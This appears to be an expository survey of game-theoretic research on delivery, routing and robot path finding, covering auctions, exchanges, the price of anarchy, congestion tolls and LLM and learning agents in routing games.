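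Under VCG, a carrier that bids honestly cannot gain by withholding orders. Its net gain is S − S₋ᵢ, where S is the total saving and S₋ᵢ is what the other carriers could save without it. Withholding an order can reduce S but does not change S₋ᵢ. An auction that shares only the actual gain cannot always guarantee that withholding orders is unprofitable.

### London deliveries without coordination

Parcel companies that serve the same streets can waste money even without trading or lying. Zhang, Escribano Macias and colleagues (2022), in *The Competition and Inefficiency in Urban Road Last-Mile Delivery*, compared separate planning by four companies with a single plan for all their customers. The companies had 11 depots in three London boroughs. Each depot had five vans with room for 100 parcels per van, and each customer had ordered ten parcels.

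The costs included £22 a day for each van, £10.25 for each hour of driving or waiting, and penalties for delays and overtime. The table shows the cost of separate planning divided by the cost of the joint plan.

| Customers | No fixed delivery times | Booked time slots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.42 | 2.04 |
| 50 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 150 | 1.12 | not tested |

With ten customers, one van could hold all 100 parcels, but if each of the four companies has a customer and plans separately, they need at least four vans. The three extra vans cost £66, which would explain most of the £76 difference between separate and joint planning when there were no fixed delivery times. With more customers, each company can fill its own vans. Booked time slots make vans harder to fill because they have to wait between deliveries or cannot reach two customers in time.

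Zhang and colleagues put the average loss at up to 37%, but do not show how they calculated it. The loss was larger in some cases, where separate planning more than doubled the cost. The results also depend on the assumed costs and on a search program that does not always find the best routes. In one standard test problem, its routes were about 10% longer than those in the best known solution, and some deliveries missed their time slots.

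The ratio that the study labels a price of anarchy measures how much the companies could save by working together. The companies never exchange customers, so the ratio doesn't show how much waste would remain after trading. Nobody has to report anything either, so the study neither tests nor assumes honest reports.

### Fifty companies that auction their customers

In a later study, Zhang, Escribano Macias and colleagues (2023), in *Last-mile Collaboration*, let companies sell customers to one another in a series of small auctions. Each round has four steps:

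1. The companies offer customers and report how much profit they would lose by giving each one up. This is the customer's reserve price.
2. All companies estimate how much profit each customer would bring them.
3. The platform selects the customers with the largest potential gains and holds a separate auction for each. A company can take part in only one auction per round, either as the seller or as a bidder.
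4. The bidders recalculate their profits more accurately. The highest bidder wins if its bid exceeds the reserve price. It pays the seller either the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher.

The platform gradually reduces the number of simultaneous auctions to one and stops when no company wants to buy the customer on offer. Each company takes part in only one auction at a time, so it avoids the losses that Sandholm's centres made when they had several open bids. All money passes directly from buyer to seller, so the budget balances.

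Zhang and colleagues assume companies report their profits honestly. They prove that the auctions then end at an allocation where no move of a single customer would raise total profit. But the payment rule gives the seller a reason to lie. Suppose a customer is worth 5 to the seller, 9 to one bidder and 6 to another. With an honest reserve price of 5, the seller receives 6. If it claims the customer is worth 8, it receives 8, but if it claims 10, it loses the sale.

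The price of stability is 1, because the most profitable allocation is stable. For the price of anarchy, Zhang and colleagues count the road links in a delivery plan, where a link is the trip between two consecutive stops. With q customers and k vans, a plan has q + k links. If k_min is the smallest number of vans that could serve everyone, the total travel cost is at most

(q + k)/(q + k_min) × (longest link)/(shortest link)

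times the optimum. With 100 customers, 20 vans of which only 10 are necessary, and links between 0.5 and 10 km long, this limit is almost 22. It becomes infinite if two customers share an address. The limit applies to every possible plan, including one made without any auctions, so it provides little information about how well the auctions work.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the ratio can reach this limit when two companies share a depot, each has one customer, and all three places are the same distance apart. Separate routes use four links and a joint route uses three, which gives a ratio of 4/3. But the separate routes are not stable, because one company can save two links by handing over its customer, while the other adds only one. The auctions would therefore reach the optimum in this example.

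The researchers tested the method on simulated customers in inner London, with an average of 20 customers per company.

| Companies | Customers | Travel cost without exchange | Travel cost after the auctions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8.50 | 3.20 | 62% |
| 30 | 600 | 11.95 | 3.57 | 70% |
| 40 | 800 | 14.00 | 3.84 | 73% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 17.74 | 4.12 | 77% |

The savings are so large partly because many small companies originally served the same area. When the number of companies and customers grew 2.5-fold, the cost without exchange roughly doubled, while the cost after the auctions rose by only 29%. In the earlier study, joint planning could save four companies with 150 customers only about 10% of their costs, although those costs also included vans and waiting time.

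The 77% saving is relative to no trade. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these results with an optimal plan, so the remaining loss is unknown. They also did not test how much the savings would shrink if companies lied.

### Contractors who exchange service visits

*The Decentralized Field Service Routing Problem* (Avraham, Raviv and Khmelnitsky, 2017) compares the results of trading with those of a planner. In its model, a company assigns repair visits to contractors who already have visits for other clients and do not want to reveal them. The company must have every visit carried out, so it pays the contractors itself and needs no outside subsidy.

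The company can give each visit to the nearest contractor, with a limit of five visits per contractor, or it can divide the visits into local groups of up to eight and hold a VCG auction for each group in turn. The contractors may then exchange the company's visits one for one, in pairs or in longer cycles.

Without payments, contractors tell an automatic controller only whether each possible exchange would benefit them, and the controller carries out exchanges that everyone involved accepts. With payments, contractors report how much they would gain or lose from each exchange. The controller chooses the exchanges with the largest total gain and transfers money so that all contractors in a cycle gain equally.

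The experiments had four contractors and 40 visits, 20 of them from the company. Each contractor's five existing visits were either scattered over the map or mostly close to his depot. The table shows the percentage of the final cost that a planner with full information could have avoided, averaged over 20 cases.

| Existing visits | Company's method | Before exchange | After exchange without payments | After exchange with payments |
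|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | nearest contractor | 9.6% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Scattered | VCG auctions | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Near the depot | nearest contractor | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Near the depot | VCG auctions | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Exchange helped most when the company had used the simple method, and in that case payments brought a clear further improvement. After the VCG auctions, there was little room for improvement.

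The percentages understate the remaining differences. Visits last 30 minutes on average, and wages for this time make up about half of the total cost. No exchange can reduce these wages, so as a share of the other costs, the avoidable loss is about twice as large. But Avraham and colleagues could not always find the optimal plan and often used a lower bound on its cost instead, which overstates the differences, especially when the existing visits were scattered.

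They also tried a negotiation in which the company offers a reward for each visit and raises it by 10% per round until a contractor accepts. When the rewards started at the wage for the visit itself, the result was almost as efficient as with VCG auctions. With scattered visits, the four contractors together earned an average profit of about 155 money units in the negotiation and 860 in the auctions. The company therefore pays contractors much more in the auctions, but the auctions give them less reason to lie. The 155 figure is based on contractors accepting the first profitable offer, but in practice they might wait for a higher one.

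Avraham and colleagues assume honest reports in all their experiments and acknowledge that none of their complete procedures is strategyproof. In a single VCG auction, contractors do best by bidding their true costs. But a contractor who expects more visits in the same area may bid below his present cost to win the first visit, because having it will make the later ones cheaper.

Contractors can also lie about their gains when they exchange visits. In one example, contractors 1 and 2 could each gain 3 from an exchange. Contractor 2 could instead trade with contractor 3, in which case contractor 2 would gain 1 and contractor 3 would gain 4. The controller should choose the first exchange, which has a total gain of 6. But if contractor 3 claims a gain of 5.50, the second exchange appears to be worth 6.50, so the controller chooses it. Contractor 3 then pays 2.25 to contractor 2 to equalise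 their reported gains, which leaves him a true gain of 1.75. The total gain falls from 6 to 5.

In the exchange without payments, a contractor can lie in a different way. If he prefers a two-way exchange to a three-way one that would benefit more people, he can falsely report that the three-way exchange would hurt him. Avraham and colleagues think that contractors will rarely know enough about one another to choose such lies well, but they did not test this with people.

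## Drivers and robots whose routes slow one another

When contractors or carriers exchange tasks, only their own routes change. On a crowded road or in a narrow warehouse aisle, a swap can also delay drivers or robots that took no part in it. The change in total travel time then combines the traders' gain with everyone else's gain or loss, so an accepted swap is certain to lower the total only if nobody else loses.

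Suppose two drivers save 3 minutes each by swapping tasks, but both now cross a busy bridge, where they delay ten other drivers by 1 minute each. The two save 6 minutes between them and the others lose 10, so total travel time rises by 4 minutes. If the original division of tasks had the lowest possible total, it is unstable, because these two drivers would swap. Congestion can therefore raise the price of stability above 1, which could not happen when swaps affected only the drivers who made them.

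Payments between the two traders would not stop the swap, because both already want it. The ten others could pay them to call it off. If each of the ten offered the equivalent of 0.70 minutes, the traders would receive 7 minutes for giving up 6, and each of the ten would still be 0.30 minutes better off. But nine such payments come to 6.30 minutes, which is already enough to persuade the traders, so each of the ten has a reason to let the others pay. The ten would also have to find out about the swap in time.

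### Two roads to the station

The standard model of congestion is a routing game, in which drivers choose routes instead of trading tasks. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) assumes that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. The delay on a road with traffic x is ℓ(x), and the total delay is the sum of x · ℓ(x) over all roads. In equilibrium, no driver could arrive sooner by changing route, so all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long.

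The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide one always takes an hour, and the narrow one takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and drives for an hour. If a planner sends the share x along the narrow road, the average time is x · x + (1 − x) · 1, which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers take an hour and half take 30 minutes, so the average is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

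Roughgarden and Tardos prove that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network with linear delays, where a road carrying traffic x takes time ax + b for some fixed, nonnegative a and b. To derive the bound, let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and g its traffic in the optimum.

- At the equilibrium delays, drivers already use the quickest routes, so the sum of f(af + b) over all roads is at most the sum of g(af + b).
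- Since fg is never more than g² + f²/4, the second sum is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total.
- Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total.

This limit no longer holds when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still takes it and drives for an hour, but a planner who sends 21% of the drivers along the wide road cuts the average to 17 minutes. As the power increases, the ratio grows without bound. Roughgarden and Tardos show that even in such networks, selfish drivers never need more total time than a planner would need for twice as much traffic.

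Adding a road can lengthen every driver's trip, as Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. Suppose two routes each consist of a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes an hour. Drivers split evenly and need 90 minutes. If a new link lets them go instantly from one narrow road to the other, they all use both narrow roads and need two hours. The optimum is still 90 minutes, so the ratio is again 4/3.

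### Four drivers on detours

The price of anarchy is higher when a single driver can affect the delays. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein prove in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (2005) that with linear delays it is exactly 5/2 if all drivers add the same amount of traffic, and about 2.618 if some add more than others. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently found similar results for drivers who add equal traffic.

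Four drivers and three places, U, V and W, are enough to reach 5/2. One-way roads lead from U to V, from U to W, from V to W and from W to V, and each takes as many minutes as it has drivers. The roads from V and W back to U take no time.

| Driver | Direct route | Minutes if all go direct | Detour | Minutes if all take detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U to V | 1 | U to W to V | 3 |
| 2 | U to W | 1 | U to V to W | 3 |
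| 3 | V to W | 1 | V to U to W | 2 |
| 4 | W to V | 1 | W to U to V | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | | 10 |

The detours are an equilibrium. If driver 1 went direct, he would be the third driver on that road and would still need 3 minutes. Driver 3 would be the second on his direct road and would still need 2 minutes. The same is true of drivers 2 and 4. The direct road is no faster for each driver partly because of the delay he would add to it himself. This effect disappears when there are many drivers and each is a negligible share of the traffic.

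The limits of 4/3 and 5/2 do not depend on the number of drivers or the size of the network, but the limit for one-for-one swaps without congestion grows with the number of tasks per driver.

### Tolls equal to the delay a driver causes

When a road with traffic x has delay ℓ(x), one more driver adds ℓ′(x) to the delay of everyone already there, or x · ℓ′(x) in total. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver that total. Roughgarden and Tardos recount a result from the 1950s that if x · ℓ(x) is convex on every road, the traffic pattern with the least total delay is the equilibrium drivers reach when each chooses the route with the lowest sum of delay and tolls.

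On Pigou's narrow road, the toll is worth x hours. Drivers then compare 2x hours of travel time and toll with the hour on the wide road, and they split evenly, as the planner would want. Those on the narrow road drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, so nobody is better off than before the toll. But the revenue is worth 15 minutes per driver across both roads, and if the toll office shares it equally, everyone ends up 15 minutes better off.

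Swapping cannot achieve this, because two drivers who change places leave the amount of traffic on each road the same. Some drivers have to move to the wide road without anyone taking their place. Once a tenth of them have moved, the narrow road takes 54 minutes, and the next driver to leave it loses 6 minutes to help drivers who have no deal with him. A toll makes him take their delay into account. A toll would also have stopped the swap at the bridge. If each trader had to pay for 5 of the 10 minutes of delay that their swap caused the others, neither would have accepted it to save 3 minutes.

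Tolls are less reliable when each driver noticeably affects the others' travel times. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that marginal-cost tolls still make the optimum an equilibrium, but that the worst equilibrium can be further from the optimum than without tolls. In the four-driver example above, the bad equilibrium survives the tolls. On his detour, driver 1 needs 3 minutes and pays a toll of 1 for delaying driver 3 by a minute, so his time plus toll is 4. On the direct road he would also need 3 minutes but would delay two drivers, for a total of 5. Driver 3's total is 3 on either route. All four drivers stay on their detours, and their total travel time remains 10 minutes instead of 4.

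Vehicles that try to minimise everybody's total travel time could replace tolls, but having only a few of them may increase it. In one example in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026), total travel time rises as the share of such vehicles grows from zero to about 5%.

### Several operators with fleets

A company that routes many vehicles takes some of this delay into account even without a toll, because part of it falls on its own fleet. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (Roman and Turrini, 2021) studies operators who each minimise the total travel time of their own vehicles. A single operator with all the traffic minimises total travel time for everyone, while countless tiny operators produce the same result as selfish drivers.

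If two operators each control half the traffic on Pigou's roads, each sends a third of all vehicles along the narrow road. With n equal operators, each sends 1/(n + 1) of all vehicles along it.

| Equal operators | Share of traffic on the narrow road | Average time | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes | 3.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 48.8 minutes | 8.3% |
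| 10 | 91% | 55.0 minutes | 22.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60 minutes | 33.3% |

For a given number of operators, the loss is greatest when their shares are roughly equal. If one of two operators has only 10% of the traffic, it sends all its vehicles along the narrow road. The larger operator responds by sending half its fleet along the wide road, and the average travel time is 45.2 minutes.

That outcome is hard to sustain if people can choose their operator. The small operator's customers arrive in 33 minutes and the large operator's in 46.5 on average, so the large operator's customers have a reason to switch. Roman and Turrini find that when vehicles choose freely, they split among the operators in the way that maximizes total travel time.

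Roman and Turrini treat Pigou's roads as the worst case for every network. They rely on a theorem that assumes each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, and the theorem does not automatically apply to large fleets with different starting points and destinations. It is therefore safer to use the table as an illustration than as a general limit.

### Robots that meet head-on

In a narrow aisle, robots going the same way can follow one another, but two that meet head-on get in each other's way. Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono (2026) model this in *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs*, where each agent chooses a path from a start to a destination. An agent's cost on each two-way link is the number of agents who use it in the opposite direction, multiplied by the link's weight. The cost does not depend on when agents travel, so it measures possible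 encounters. The total cost counts each possible encounter once.

When an agent changes its path to lower its own cost, the total falls by the same amount, even though the change affects other agents. This is because an encounter adds equally to both agents' costs, and when one agent avoids it, so does the other. Selfish changes that affect no one else always lower the total, but this case shows that changes affecting others can lower it too.

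The path changes must therefore end, and the optimum must be an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. With k agents, the number of changes is at most k² times the number of two-way links times the largest weight. Finding the optimum is much harder, since even deciding whether the agents can avoid all encounters is NP-hard.

The price of anarchy has no limit. Suppose three places, A, B and C, are all linked to one another, and two agents start at each place, one bound for each of the other two. If all six go direct, each meets one agent coming the other way and has a cost of 1. An agent that went through the third place instead would meet two, so none of them changes route. In the optimum, all six travel round the triangle in the same direction, three of them the long way, and the total cost is 0 because no agents meet.

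Hanaka and colleagues compare a cost of 6, the sum of the agents' own costs, with a cost of 0. Their formula for the total counts each encounter once, which would give 3 instead of 6, but the ratio is infinite either way.

The three agents who need to go the long way must change together to reach the optimum. An agent who changed alone would raise its cost from 1 to 2. If two changed together, each would still have a cost of 1, and the third would gain by following only after they had changed. The three drivers with tasks in three districts had the same difficulty.

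The ratio is infinite because the model doesn't count distance. Suppose each link takes a minute and each encounter delays both agents by another minute. The six agents then take 12 minutes in total if they go direct and 9 if they all travel in one direction. They are still stuck, but the ratio is only 4/3.

### Language models and learning vehicles

Bounds on equilibria apply to agents only if they reach one. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested whether 18 agents running on the language model GPT-4o would do so. The agents played a version of Braess's network for 40 rounds, as people had in an earlier experiment. In the first network, each of two routes combines a road that costs 210 points with a road that costs 10 points for every agent on it. An even split costs each agent 300 points and is both the equilibrium and the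 optimum. The second network adds a free link that lets agents avoid the 210-point roads by using both congested ones. In equilibrium, all 18 agents take the link, at a cost of 360 points each. In the optimum, two agents take the link and eight take each of the other routes, at an average cost of 298 points, so selfish choices raise the average cost by 21%.

The researchers varied what the agents saw of earlier rounds: either the full conversation or a summary, either their own choices or everyone's, and either their payoffs or their regret, which is how much more they could have earned on the best route.

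| Players in the network with the link | Average number on the link, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Agents with a summary, own choices and regret | 17.7 |
| People in the earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| Agents with the full conversation, everyone's choices and payoffs | 4.7 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |
| Optimum | 2 |

The averages imply a cost of about 358 for the agents in the first row, which is 20% above the optimum, and at least 336 for the people.

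Agents with the full conversation used the link less, but not because they cared about one another. In the network without the link, they tended to crowd onto one road, leaving only about 15% of the agents on the other. This implies an average cost of at least 344, when the optimum is 300. With summaries, about 40% of the agents took the quieter road, which implies an average cost of at least about 304. Summaries thus brought the agents closer to equilibrium in both networks, which lowered their average cost without the link but raised it with the link. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same histories.

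Learning agents can also miss an optimum that would suit them all. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 22 drivers choosing between two routes. The shorter route ends at a yield sign, while the slightly longer one has priority. If everyone takes the shorter route, no driver can gain by switching and total travel time is as low as possible. The simulated human drivers learned to do this in 200 days. Ten of them then switched to autonomous vehicles that had to learn their routes from scratch, while the others kept to their habits.

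Vehicles trained to minimize only their own travel time did not settle on the shorter route. After training, the average time for all 22 drivers was 63 to 67 seconds, depending on the learning algorithm. When the vehicles' reward also included a penalty for the delay they caused other autonomous vehicles, the average fell to 54 or 55 seconds and nearly all of them chose the shorter route. Selfish learning made trips take 16% to 26% longer. Selfish and common interests coincided in this game, whose price of anarchy is 1, so the loss came from the learning process.

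The penalty works like a marginal-cost toll that nobody has to collect, but to calculate it the researchers must rerun the simulation once for each vehicle, with that vehicle removed. They also tested a penalty for delaying anyone in a model of the real road network of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and common interests differ. With 10 learning vehicles among 111 drivers, the total travel time fell by only 5 seconds out of 27,494. Psarou and colleagues did not calculate the optimum for this network.

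*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) specifies a task-trading experiment in which three language-model agents with private costs divide five tasks. The benchmark is the assignment with the lowest total cost, with a check that no agent envies another.

### Paths for robots that may lie

A central planner can keep robots from colliding, but it needs to know how much a delay costs each of them. In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each robot or drone reports the value of reaching its destination and the cost of each time step. The planner chooses the paths that maximise total value minus total cost, and charges each robot for the loss it causes the others, as in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction.

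Suppose robots A and B reach a corridor that has room for only one, and whichever goes second is delayed by 4 steps. Each step of delay costs A 3 and B 1. The planner lets A go first and charges it 4, the cost of B's delay. B could go first by claiming a cost of more than 3 per step, but it would then pay 12 for A's delay to avoid a delay that costs it 4.

Auctions of this kind among carriers may need outside money, because a carrier that stays out keeps its own orders and their profits. Here, a robot that stays out makes no trip, so all payments go to the planner.

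The payments guarantee honesty if the planner finds the best set of paths, but finding it quickly becomes impractical as the number of robots grows. An ordinary approximate search loses this guarantee because the robots' reports influence which plans it examines. A robot could exaggerate its costs to steer the search towards a plan that suits it.

Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by fixing the possible plans before looking at the reported costs:

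1. The planner draws a number of random priority orders, 100 in most of the tests.
2. For each order, the first robot gets its shortest path. Each later robot gets the shortest path that avoids all the earlier ones.
3. The planner compares the resulting plans and chooses the one with the highest reported total.
4. Each robot pays the difference between what the others would gain under the plan that is best for them and what they gain under the chosen plan.

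A false report can change which of the 100 plans the planner chooses, but cannot add a new one. The planner chooses the optimal plan from this fixed set, so honesty is again each robot's best strategy. The method assumes that robots report their starting points and destinations truthfully.

The researchers compared the method, which tries 100 random orders, with an exact method and with a single random order, similar to the first-come-first-served rule in European drone regulations. The exact method gave the best results but could not handle large groups within the time limit of 60 or 90 minutes. Trying 100 orders gave better results than a single order and worked with far more robots than the exact method, including 1,810 on one map, where most payments were zero or very small. But ten robots have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so 100 random ones may miss much better plans. The largest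 groups had no known optimum for comparison, so the remaining loss is unknown.
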